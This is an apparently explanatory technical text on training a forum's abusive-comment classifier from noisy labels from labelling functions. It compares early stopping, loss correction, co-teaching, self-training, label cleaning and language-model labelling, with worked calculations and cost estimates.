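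Training goes through the same comments many times, and a classifier usually learns the general pattern before the exceptions. A pretrained model such as BERT already represents many hostile comments in similar ways, so small changes to its weights can separate most of them from friendly ones. At first, the many correct labels outweigh a wrong one, such as "harmless" for "Please do us all a favour and leave". Once the classifier fits most comments, their loss is close to zero and they hardly change the weights. Most of the remaining loss then comes from wrong labels, so the classifier memorises them if training continues.

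Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained a classifier on photographs, 39.4% of which had the wrong label. After two passes through the data, its predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels. After 40 passes, they differed from only 0.6%.

Early stopping means keeping a version of the classifier from before it memorises the errors. Developers usually test the classifier at intervals on a validation set, a small set of items kept out of training, and keep the version that does best. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested whether the labels in this set have to be correct. They trained RoBERTa on eight WRENCH datasets with five methods, from plain fine-tuning to more elaborate ones, and varied how they chose the stopping point and other settings.

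All five methods beat the weak labels they were trained on when the validation set had gold labels. When the labelling functions had labelled the validation set too, the methods barely beat the weak labels and did no better than with randomly chosen settings. This matches the earlier forum example, where a classifier that copied the labelling functions got a perfect score when tested on those functions' labels.

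A clean set of only a handful of items usually did better than the weak labels, and the benefit levelled off at around 30 items per class. But a recall measured on 30 abusive comments has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points, so the forum could use a set that size to reject a bad version but not to choose between two similar ones.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) presents Label Wave, a method for choosing when to stop training without a validation set. It uses changes in the classifier's predictions on the training data to find the point where the classifier moves from learning mostly correct labels to learning wrong ones. That point may not exist if the classifier learns the labelling functions' mistakes as quickly as the correct labels, as BERT nearly did on the Hausa headlines.

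More pretraining makes early stopping more useful. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million, 10 million and 100 billion words. With little pretraining, the model fitted the weak labels faster than the correct ones and had difficulty becoming more accurate than the weak labels at any point. With the most pretraining, the model at first agreed better with the correct labels than with the weak ones, although it was trained only on the weak ones. It then drifted towards the weak labels. The 1-million-word model was also smaller, but the other two were the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them.

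### Finishing on clean labels

The moderators can also train on their clean comments. Zhu and colleagues first trained a classifier on weak labels, using the clean items to choose the settings, and then trained it further on those same clean items. This second stage usually helped, even with only five clean items per class.

It also removed most of the differences between methods. With 50 clean items per class, plain fine-tuning followed by the clean stage matched or beat two elaborate methods followed by the same stage. These were COSINE, described below, and L2R, which adjusts the weight of each training item to improve results on the clean set. Both take far more computing power than plain fine-tuning. With that many clean items, training on them alone also does nearly as well on most of these tasks.

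Zhu and colleagues varied the share of clean items whose correct label matched the weak label. Results were best when about half matched, and much worse when more than 70% did. Clean items that match may reinforce what the classifier has already learned from the labelling functions, including their mistakes. On most datasets, even a clean set with no matches worked well.

On the forum, a random sample would therefore be a poor choice, because about 94% of its weak labels would be right. The audit is a better source of comments with clean labels. It found 99 comments that the functions had wrongly flagged and 46 abusive ones they had missed, and the moderators can combine these 145 with a similar number of comments whose weak labels were right.

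### Loss correction

Loss correction adjusts the training loss for known error rates. These form a noise matrix, which gives the probability of each weak label for each true class. If comments without a vote count as harmless and stay in the training data, the forum's matrix is:

| | Labelled "abusive" | Labelled "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| Harmless comments | 0.021 | 0.979 |

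The version called forward correction multiplies the classifier's prediction by this matrix before computing the loss. Suppose the classifier gives a comment a 0.90 probability of abuse, but its weak label is "harmless". The calculation has two steps:

probability of a "harmless" label = 0.90 × 0.425 + 0.10 × 0.979 ≈ 0.48

loss = −ln 0.48 ≈ 0.73

Without the correction, the loss would be −ln 0.10, or 2.30. The correction makes it much smaller because the functions often miss abuse. After training, the moderators use the classifier's own probability, without the matrix.

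Backward correction, described in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), leaves the prediction alone and multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix. For a comment labelled "abusive", this gives:

corrected loss = 1.767 × (loss if abusive) − 0.767 × (loss if harmless)

If the matrix is right, the expected value of the corrected loss equals the loss on correct labels. But the corrected loss on a single comment can be negative. If a comment is labelled "abusive" and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.90, the corrected loss is −1.58, and at 0.99 it is −3.51. A flexible classifier can keep lowering its loss by pushing such probabilities closer to 1. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) notes that forward correction avoids the numerical problems of inverting the matrix.

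A small clean set can be enough to estimate the matrix. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) notes that a matrix for five classes has only 25 entries. Developers without gold labels can estimate it from the outputs of a classifier trained without correction (*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). This could fail badly on the forum, because a classifier that had learned to copy the labelling functions would make their labels look almost free of errors.

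Both corrections assume class-conditional noise, so they fail when the noise depends on features. If the insult list alone supplied the forum's labels, even forward correction wouldn't stop the classifier from learning the word list. Its loss would still be lowest when it gave every comment with a listed word a probability of one and every other comment zero. This fits the earlier experiments, where even the true error rates barely helped BERT with word-list errors.

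Stephan and colleagues make the same objection to noise matrices. They designed SepLL to separate evidence of a text's class from features that only trigger a particular function. Their network computes a score for each class and each function, then predicts which functions voted by adding each function's score to the score of the class it votes for. On the forum, the word "idiot" could raise only the insult list's score, while general hostility would raise the "abusive" score, which counts towards both the insult list and the threat pattern. Developers then classify new texts using only the class scores.

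SepLL averaged 83.1% on eight WRENCH tasks, compared with 77.7% for RoBERTa trained on majority-vote labels. Over 90% of the gain came from two tasks, finding married couples and sorting questions by type. When Stephan and colleagues added COSINE to both methods, SepLL's lead shrank to 1 point.

### Co-teaching

*Co-teaching* (2018) trains two classifiers at once and gives both the same small batches of items. Each classifier computes its loss on every item, and the items with the lowest loss become training data for the other classifier. The share kept depends on the estimated noise rate. If that rate is 5%, for example, 95 comments from a batch of 100 are kept. Exchanging the selections makes each classifier less likely to reinforce its own early mistakes.

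The assumption that wrong labels have a high loss often fails when a rule makes the same mistake many times. If the insult list flags every comment like "I was an idiot to buy this phone", both classifiers soon learn to predict "abusive" for such comments. These comments then have a low loss and stay in the training data, while correctly labelled abuse with unusual wording may have a higher loss and be removed.

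Co-teaching did badly on the Hausa headlines in the BERT experiments, and it did badly again with a newer model. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, fine-tuned on the same headlines. Accuracy was 49.8% with ordinary training and 46.5% with co-teaching.

They also tested how well low loss identifies correct labels on TREC, a dataset of questions sorted into six types. When 40% of the labels were wrong at random, only 60% of the labels selected for their low loss were right, no better than choosing at random. This is surprising, because loss separated random errors from correct labels well on AG-News. The labels may have been selected too late in training, after the model had memorised some of the errors.

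### Self-training

Self-training replaces the weak labels with a classifier's own predictions. *Customer Sentiment Analysis using Weak Supervision for Customer-Agent Chat* (2021) describes one such method, COSINE. The developers first fine-tune a language model, called the teacher, on the weak labels and stop early. The teacher then labels all the texts, including those that no labelling function voted on. A second model, the student, trains on these new labels, with more weight on those the teacher is most confident about. A penalty on very confident predictions reduces the influence of wrong labels. Another term in the loss, for contrastive learning, makes the student's representations more similar for texts with the same label and less similar for texts with different labels. The student then supplies the labels for the next round.

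This assumes that confident predictions are usually right. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption on easy and hard tasks in *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision*. The table shows F1 for OntoNotes, a task of finding names in text, and accuracy for the other tasks. The last column shows their proposed method, which also adjusts the teacher.

| Task | Majority vote | Teacher | COSINE | Adjusted teacher |
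|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 70.2% | 89.9% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| AG-News topics | 63.8% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| TREC questions | 60.8% | 69.0% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Yorùbá headlines | 58.1% | 65.4% | 68.9% | 72.6% |
| Hausa headlines | 47.9% | 46.7% | 49.7% | 59.1% |
| OntoNotes names | 58.9% | 68.3% | 64.6% | 74.6% |

On Yelp, COSINE came within 2 points of training on correct labels, but it gained only 3 points on the Hausa headlines and lost nearly 4 on OntoNotes. Feature-dependent noise can therefore make self-training fail when the teacher has learned the labelling functions' mistakes. On the forum, if the teacher gave "I was an idiot to buy this phone" a 97% probability of being abusive, the student would train on that wrong label with a high weight.

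Meta Self-Refinement first trains a copy of the student for one step on the teacher's labels. It then measures the copy's loss on a clean validation set and adjusts the teacher to lower that loss. This worked much better on the hard tasks, but the method learns from the clean items at every step, whereas COSINE uses them only to choose settings. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare Meta Self-Refinement with plain fine-tuning followed by a final stage of training on the same clean items, so the extra complexity may not be worthwhile.

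### Removing suspect labels

*Confident Learning* (2019) presents a way to estimate how many labels are wrong, find the wrong ones and train on the rest. On the forum, the moderators could split the training comments into four parts. They would train a classifier on three parts and use it to predict the fourth, repeating this until every comment had a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. They would then compute the average predicted probability of abuse among comments labelled "abusive". If this was 0.65, any comment labelled "harmless" with a probability above 0.65 would be a suspected error. They would look for wrong "abusive" labels in the same way, remove the comments with suspected errors and train again.

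Holding out a quarter of the comments prevents the classifier from memorising their individual errors. But if the insult list has mislabelled complaints about phones in all four parts, the classifier still learns the mistake from the three parts it trains on. Confident learning assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the comment's true class, and Li and colleagues found that it performed worse when errors followed a pattern. When they changed 40% of the labels in a 100-class photograph dataset to a similar class, only 56% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong.

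The forum's moderators could read the suspect comments instead of deleting them. These comments are more likely than random ones to have wrong labels, so reading them would be a quick way to find clean comments that contradict the functions. This would still miss mistakes that the classifier had learned to repeat.

### A method with two adapters

Yuan and colleagues try to avoid co-teaching's reliance on the model being trained. Their method, Delora, keeps a language model's original weights fixed and adds two low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The training loss lets the first adapter change quickly at the start and slowly later, and does the opposite for the second. The first should therefore learn mostly correct labels and the second mostly errors. A label counts as correct if the model's loss on it is lower with the first adapter than with the second.

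GPT-4o labels every training text. The texts where it agrees with the given label serve as examples of correct labels, and randomly changed labels as examples of wrong ones. After the adapters have separated out the texts with suspect labels, GPT-4o relabels those texts, and a separate classifier is trained on the full dataset.

| Training data | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Delora |
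|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa headlines | 50% | 49.8% | 46.5% | 60.1% |
| Yorùbá headlines | 33% | 67.0% | 66.2% | 78.6% |
| Film-review sentences, random errors | 40% | 64.6% | 67.2% | 95.8% |

These are large gains, including on word-list errors. But the adapters still rely on the model learning correct labels before errors, which was much less true of the Hausa headlines. GPT-4o's knowledge may account for much of the improvement on the headlines. It can't be the whole explanation on TREC, where GPT-4o alone was 71.4% accurate and Delora reached 97.6% with 40% random errors. Settling the question for the headlines would require comparing Delora with a classifier trained directly on GPT-4o's labels.

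### Finding errors after the model has memorised them

Sometimes developers have only a finished model and its training data. Once a model has memorised a wrong label, its loss on that label is low, so loss no longer reveals the error. Li and colleagues use gradients instead. A gradient shows how each weight would change if training continued on one example. Memorising a label makes these changes tiny, but their relative sizes still form a pattern across the weights. Their audit compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class. It then replaces the label with the other class whose average pattern is closest, recomputes the example's pattern, and flags the example if the new label fits better.

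The audit needs no gold labels, but it worked much worse on text than on photographs. On average across nine text settings with 38% to 40% wrong labels, it ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one 72% of the time, compared with 53% to 58% for other methods that use only the final model. It usually flagged only 1% to 12% of the examples.

The audit found between 2% and 14% of the wrong labels, depending on the model, in news articles with human labelling errors. Of these tests, this was the closest to feature-dependent noise. The image tests suggest that the audit mostly misses errors between similar classes. Removing the flagged photographs and retraining raised accuracy by an average of 11.5 points, but Li and colleagues don't report a retraining test on text, and they didn't test the audit on errors from labelling functions.

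The forum's moderators train their own classifier, so they can use an easier method. They can save an early version, before it has memorised many errors, and look for labels with a high loss under it. On the photographs with 39.4% wrong labels, loss after two passes separated wrong from right labels slightly better than the gradient audit did after 40 passes.

### An order of work for the forum

After checking the probabilities against the audit, the moderators can start with soft labels for the 44,082 comments that have a vote. They then split the 1,400 audited comments at random into two halves, each with 200 comments that the functions labelled abusive and 500 others.

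They fine-tune a pretrained model on the soft labels, test it regularly on the first half, and keep the version that does best. They then train that version further on clean comments from the same half, which should contain about 50 wrongly flagged comments and 23 missed ones. They add about as many correctly labelled comments from both classes to these.

The moderators use the second half to set the threshold, because the formula for class-conditional noise doesn't fit the functions' errors and the final training stage also shifts the classifier's probabilities. They have to weight the results, since each comment that the functions labelled abusive represents about 38 on the forum and each of the others represents about 185.

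Suppose that, at one threshold, the classifier flags 140 of the 150 abusive comments in the first group and 8 of the 23 in the second:

recall = (140 × 38 + 8 × 185) / (150 × 38 + 23 × 185) ≈ 68%

Without the weights, recall would appear to be 148 out of 173, or 86%. If the classifier also flags 12 harmless comments from the first group and 3 from the second, its weighted precision is about 87%. The moderators can repeat this calculation at several thresholds and choose the balance of precision and recall they want. They should then test the chosen threshold on the 600 gold-labelled comments from the section for gay and transgender members, where the functions made the most mistakes.

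## When labelling functions are worth using

The forum's moderators have now read 2,500 comments: 500 while writing the functions, 1,400 for the audit and 600 from the section for gay and transgender members. They could have trained a classifier on those gold labels without writing any functions, or paid to have a language model label all 100,000 comments.

Researchers compare labelling functions with hand labelling by finding the crossover point, the number of gold labels at which a classifier trained on gold labels alone performs as well as one trained using weak labels. A forum that can easily afford more gold labels than that doesn't need labelling functions.

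### The early case for functions

Ratner and colleagues ran an experiment during a one-day course that taught researchers to find married couples in the news. The course took seven hours, including the lessons. A crowd worker who spent 10 seconds on each sentence could label about 2,500 in that time, so Ratner and colleagues compared classifiers trained on each participant's weak labels with classifiers trained on random sets of 2,500 hand labels.

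| Source of labels | Mean F1 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 participants' functions | 30.4% | 12.0% | 48.7% |
| 15 sets of hand labels | 20.9% | 11.7% | 29.5% |

Eight of the 14 participants matched or beat the hand labels. The lowest scorers tended to write functions that seldom voted "not married". The highest scorers had one or two functions that voted "not married" on a large share of the sentences, as the forum's polite-phrase pattern votes "harmless".

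For the same number of hours, writing functions would probably cost more than hand labelling, because every participant could program in Python and programmers usually earn more than crowd workers. The task also suited functions. Fewer than one sentence in ten names a married couple, so 2,500 hand labels include only about 200 positive examples. The classifiers had to learn nearly everything from those examples, because pretrained models such as BERT didn't exist yet.

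*Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) reported much larger savings at Google. To find content on a particular topic, a developer wrote ten functions and ran them over 684,000 items. The resulting classifier was as good as one trained on about 80,000 hand labels. On a second task, finding references to a category of products, a classifier built with eight functions and 6.5 million items was as good as one trained on about 12,000 hand labels.

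The topic was very rare, which helps to explain the figure of 80,000. Only 0.86% of the test items were about it, and at that rate 80,000 hand labels would contain about 690 positive examples. Another part of the explanation is that the end classifier was a logistic regression, which usually needs far more examples than a pretrained language model.

These numbers overstate the saving, because the developers also had hand-labelled development sets of 11,000 items for the topic task and 14,000 for the product task. The product set was larger than the 12,000 hand labels that the product functions replaced. The product results are also hard to reconcile, since the classifier trained with those functions scored 5% higher than one trained on all 14,000 development labels.

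A forum with only word lists probably won't match Google's results, because Google's functions could also draw on resources that few forums have, such as internal topic models and a database of facts that supplied keywords in ten languages. When Bach and colleagues kept only the pattern rules, F1 was 14% lower on the topic task and 38% lower on the product task than that of a classifier trained on the development set alone.

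### Training on a few clean labels instead

Methods for training on weak labels need a clean validation set, so Zhu and colleagues, in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested training on those clean items instead. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on small clean sets from the same eight WRENCH datasets and compared it with COSINE, the self-training method, which used the same clean items for validation.

COSINE did better than fine-tuning on clean items when there were fewer than five clean items per class. With ten per class, fine-tuning did better on three of the four text-classification tasks. On the fourth, AG-News, whether it did better at 20 per class depended on the fine-tuning method. For sorting sentences by the relation they express, fine-tuning often needed 10 to 20 clean items per class to beat COSINE. For finding names in text, 50 clean sentences were enough on one dataset, but OntoNotes required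 400, which is only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences that COSINE had.

Ten film reviews per class is 20 in total, which one person could label in under an hour. Writing functions for the same task requires someone who knows the subject and can program.

That comparison understates the value of weak labels, because developers can also train on weak labels first and clean ones afterwards. Even with this approach, weak labels improved the result by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets when there were 50 clean items per class.

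The forum's development set of 500 comments contains about 50 abusive ones. If the forum resembled these datasets, a classifier trained on the development set alone would do almost as well as one that also used labelling functions, and the moderators could train it before writing any functions.

### Crossover points on harder tasks

Zhang and colleagues replied with BoxWRENCH, the collection of harder tasks that they also used to compare label models. They first repeated the experiment on six of the older datasets and got largely the same result, with crossover points below 200 gold labels on four of them. They then ran it on the BoxWRENCH tasks. Their weak-label classifier could also train on the gold labels afterwards, so the comparison tested whether weak labels still added anything.

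| Task | Classes | Crossover point, in gold labels | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, questions to a bank | 77 | above 1,000 | above 13 |
| Amazon31, product reviews | 31 | above 1,000 | above 32 |
| ChemProt, original functions | 10 | about 800 | about 80 |
| ChemProt, improved functions | 10 | about 1,600 | about 160 |
| Claude9, unfair contract terms | 9 | above 200 | above 22 |

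Much of the disagreement on Banking77 comes from the number of classes. Ten labels per class is 20 labels for film reviews and 770 for Banking77. A crossover just above 1,000 labels would be about 13 per class, close to what Zhu and colleagues found. The two studies may therefore agree on how many examples a pretrained model needs per class, and differ over how much labelling that requires in total.

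Imbalance matters most on Claude9, where more than 90% of the clauses belong to one class. A random 200 clauses would contain fewer than 20 unfair ones, spread over eight kinds, so some kinds would have one example or none. Training on 200 gold labels alone gave an F1 of 0.35, and adding weak labels raised it to 0.58. With weak labels and only 100 gold labels, F1 was 0.48, still higher than with 200 gold labels alone. One of the researchers, a law student, wrote the labelling functions after looking at only 24 labelled clauses.

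Labelling functions are also useful in specialist subjects such as law and chemistry, where each gold label takes an expert's time but a single expert-written rule can label thousands of items. On ChemProt, the researchers consulted a doctoral student in neuroscience with knowledge of chemistry and biology, then changed some keywords and made seven functions account for the distance between the two names. Coverage fell from 86% to 81%, but precision rose from 55% to 63% and the crossover point doubled.

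The benefit of labelling functions can become small well before the crossover. The ChemProt crossover of 1,600 is based on F1. Measured by accuracy, the improved functions added 10 points with 200 gold labels, 4 points with 401 and only half a point with 803. The comparison also doesn't count the 250 labelled examples that the people who wrote the functions consulted for each of Banking77 and Amazon31. The classifiers trained on gold labels alone didn't get those examples.

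No experiment varied the number of classes, the class imbalance or the need for expertise while keeping the other two fixed, so their separate effects are uncertain. Together, they plausibly explain why labelling functions looked unnecessary on the older datasets, which had few classes and familiar subjects.

Labelling functions can also save work when the same task comes up in another language. Zhang and colleagues translated Chinese and Japanese requests to a voice assistant into English, ran the existing English functions on the translations, and used the resulting labels to train classifiers on the original text. The crossover points were above 1,000 without any new functions. Insults may be harder to translate accurately than requests to play music.

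### Personal attacks on Wikipedia

Labelling the forum's content involves only two classes and no specialist knowledge, but abuse is rare. *Cheap Learning* (Castro-González, Chung and colleagues, 2024) is the closest real comparison. It tested several methods on Wikipedia discussion comments, 11.7% of which contain a personal attack, using 16 to 1,024 labelled comments. It measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The forum's combined labels would score 81% on this measure, despite missing 42.5% of the abuse, because the harmless class is so easy to label.

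Fine-tuning a small version of BERT gave the best results when the labelled comments were a random sample, but the labelling functions did best when half of the comments were attacks. With half attacks, most methods reached 70% to 80% after a few hundred labels. However, finding 512 attacks by random sampling would mean reading about 4,400 comments.

Castro-González and colleagues used the gold labels to set the functions' weights, and they consulted 100 more labelled comments while writing the functions. The forum's functions don't have this help. The researchers also applied the combined votes directly to the test comments, without training an end classifier on the votes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the full method would have done.

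GPT-4, now several generations old, scored about 80% with no training labels. GPT-3.5 scored only somewhat lower, but it was much more prone to assign one class too often. A forum that uses a language model therefore still needs an audit.

### Labels from a language model

In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can replace human labellers. The task was to find tweets that report a specific threat, such as a named piece of malware. Two experts labelled 2,000 tweets, and the researchers kept the 1,897 on which the experts agreed. They set aside 400 for testing and used the other 1,497 for training. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, labelled another 11,451 tweets using a written definition and no examples.

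They then fine-tuned four small language models that had already been pretrained on cybersecurity text.

| Training labels | Number | F1, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,497 | 93.5% to 95.4% |
| Language model | 11,451 | 92.4% to 93.3% |
| Language model, reduced set | 1,497 | 90.2% to 92.4% |

Every model did better when trained on the human labels than on the machine labels, but never by more than 3 points. With equal numbers of labels, the difference was about 3 points throughout. Using all 11,451 machine labels narrowed it. Only one of the four models did better with both kinds of label than with human labels alone. The researchers mixed the two kinds in a single training set and didn't test training on the clean labels last, which had worked for Zhu and colleagues.

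The labelling job, including a trial of three language models, cost less than $0.70. If the experts took 45 seconds per tweet, they spent 50 hours labelling.

The result probably overstates the language model's performance. Dropping the tweets on which the experts disagreed removed many of the hardest cases, and relevant tweets weren't rare, making up about 62% of those that remained. Llama's F1 fell from 92% to 83% on a sample from one older dataset and to 72% on a sample from another. The researchers suspect that the written definition didn't match what the second dataset's annotators had counted as a threat. A forum could have the same problem if its prompt leaves out customs that its moderators take for granted.

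A pretrained classifier may not need many machine labels. Khan and Misri also trained Laya on smaller sets of their machine-labelled messages. Its accuracy was 69.4% before fine-tuning, 79.8% with 564 messages, 84.8% with 1,413 and 86.9% with all 2,818. Adding the last quarter of the messages made no measurable difference to accuracy. Laya needed about 859 messages, or 24 for each possible answer, to reach 82%, while the simpler word-count classifier needed 1,451.

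These numbers are a lower limit for real use because the same language model generated the training and test messages. Label errors raise the number of labels needed. Khan and Misri roughly estimate that the full set, with a fifth of its labels wrong at random, was worth about 1,100 correct labels. Coming within 5 points of the final accuracy took 2 messages per answer on the easiest of the seven tasks and 66 on the hardest, which involved several languages.

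Neither study included labelling functions. Other evidence is mixed. Qwen3Guard missed far fewer of the hateful sentences without slurs than a keyword list did, but on SemEval the functions' majority vote was much more accurate than Llama 3 70B. A language model is likely to do well when its definitions of the categories match the forum's, and abuse is a more familiar category than SemEval's nine relations.

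### What each method costs the forum

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text about four characters long. The Wikipedia comments averaged 402 characters, or roughly 100 tokens. If the forum's comments are as long, and each request also includes 500 tokens of written rules and returns a 5-token answer, labelling 100,000 comments takes 60 million tokens of input and 0.5 million of output.

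| Model | Price per million tokens, input | Price per million tokens, output | Cost for the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $62.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $12.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $6.25 |

The rates for Haiku, an older model, come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*. GPT-5.6 Luna cost about five times as much until July, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The price of its successor, GPT-6 Luna, comes from *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* by CostBench, which checked OpenAI's rates in October. OpenAI halves the price for batches of requests that can wait.

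Stronger models cost more. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse stored input with Claude Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the ordinary rate, so the ordinary rate is $8. At that rate, the forum's input would cost $480. Output costs can also rise if a model reasons before it answers. With 300 tokens of reasoning per comment, the bill for GPT-6 Luna would rise by $15.

The moderators' time costs far more than this. Suppose they earn $20 an hour and take 45 seconds per comment. Learning to write functions and then writing them takes seven hours, as in the Snorkel course, and writing a prompt takes one hour. Both methods need the development set of 500 comments, the audit of 1,400 and the extra check of 600.

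| Method | Comments read | Hours of reading | Hours of writing | Model charges | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People label everything | 100,000 | 1,250 | 0 | $0 | $25,000 |
| People label a random sample | 2,500 | 31.25 | 0 | $0 | $625 |
| Labelling functions | 2,500 | 31.25 | 7 | $0 | $765 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2,500 | 31.25 | 1 | $6 | $651 |

All the methods except labelling everything by hand cost nearly the same, because most of the money pays for gold labels that the moderators need anyway. When Huang and colleagues introduced Alchemist in 2024, labelling with GPT-4 was so expensive that the low cost of labelling functions was a strong argument for weak supervision. At current prices, labelling functions save the forum $6 in charges compared with a prompt, but take six more hours of work.

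Labelling functions would become cheaper than GPT-6 Luna at about 1.9 million comments, where the model's charges exceed the $120 of extra writing time. Even then, the forum could pay $1.25 to have the model label only 20,000 comments, about 2,000 of them abusive, and train an end classifier on those to handle the rest.

The hand-labelled sample has a different weakness, which is that only about 250 of its 2,500 randomly chosen comments are abusive. If the moderators keep 1,000 comments for testing, they have about 150 abusive ones left for training. The test set then has only about 100 abusive comments, so the measured recall has a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points.

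Functions can help here even if nobody trains on their labels. The moderators found 301 abusive comments by reading 400 that the functions had flagged. They would have had to read about 3,000 random comments to find as many. The 2,500 comments they have read contain about 490 abusive ones, nearly twice as many as a random sample of that size. Most of these use the listed insults and threats, so the moderators still need the random comments to learn what other abuse looks like. A language model's labels could also guide the search, and would probably turn up more varied abuse.

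For this forum, a sensible first step is to train one classifier on the development set, which takes no extra reading, and another on a language model's labels. Both can finish training on the same half of the audit, and the moderators can compare them on the other half. Labelling functions are then worth adding if they use information that the language model can't get from the text, such as whether the moderators later suspended the comment's author.

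### After a change in the rules

Hand labels can become unusable when a category's definition changes. While Bach and colleagues were working on the product task, Google widened the category to include accessories and parts. The developers then had to relabel or discard every item that people had labelled as outside the category. Even keeping only the old positive labels slightly lowered the classifier's F1. With labelling functions, one developer could write eight rules for the new definition and run them over all 6.5 million items.

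Suppose the forum decides that posting someone's home address also counts as abuse. A moderator could write a function for addresses in about an hour and run it over the whole forum in minutes. With a language model, the moderator would add a sentence to the prompt and pay another $6. Either takes far less work than reading 100,000 comments again.

The gold labels need updating too. The new rule can't change a label from abusive to harmless, so the moderators only have to reread the comments labelled harmless. There are 1,053 of these in the audit and 510 in the extra check, and rereading them would take almost 20 hours at the usual speed. Looking only for addresses would be faster, but it would still probably take longer than changing the function or the prompt.

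Labels from labelling functions are easier to reproduce than labels from a prompted language model. A keyword rule gives the same votes every time, and the forum can store it with the dataset. The company behind a hosted language model may change or withdraw it, and the same prompt can then give different labels. The forum can avoid this by keeping its own copy of an openly available model.

### Privacy and readable rules

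Castro-González and colleagues point out that labelling functions can run on an ordinary laptop, so the comments never have to leave the forum. This matters little for public comments but a lot for private messages, which members may not want an outside company to process. Anthropic offers processing within the United States for an extra 10% on recent models, but the text still goes to another company. The forum could avoid that by running an open model such as Llama 3.3 70B itself, if it has the hardware.

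At Google, some functions relied on internal models or data that were too slow, expensive or private to use on live content. The forum's functions could likewise look up past suspensions, even if the classifier trained on their labels reads only the comment. A language model could use the same records only if the moderators included them in the prompt.

Readable rules are also easy to repair, as the moderators found when they removed "queer" from the insult list. Label models can also help find bad functions. On a third task at Google, with 140 sources of labels, the developers used the estimated accuracies to find sources that nobody had known were poor, then repaired or removed them. A moderator who labels with a language model can edit the prompt, but can't be sure which other labels the edit will change.

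This advantage applies to the training labels, not to the classifier trained on them. If the classifier flags "nobody wants you here", the labelling functions can't be used to explain why, because none of them voted on that phrase. A member who appeals would get no clearer an explanation than if people or a language model had labelled the training data.
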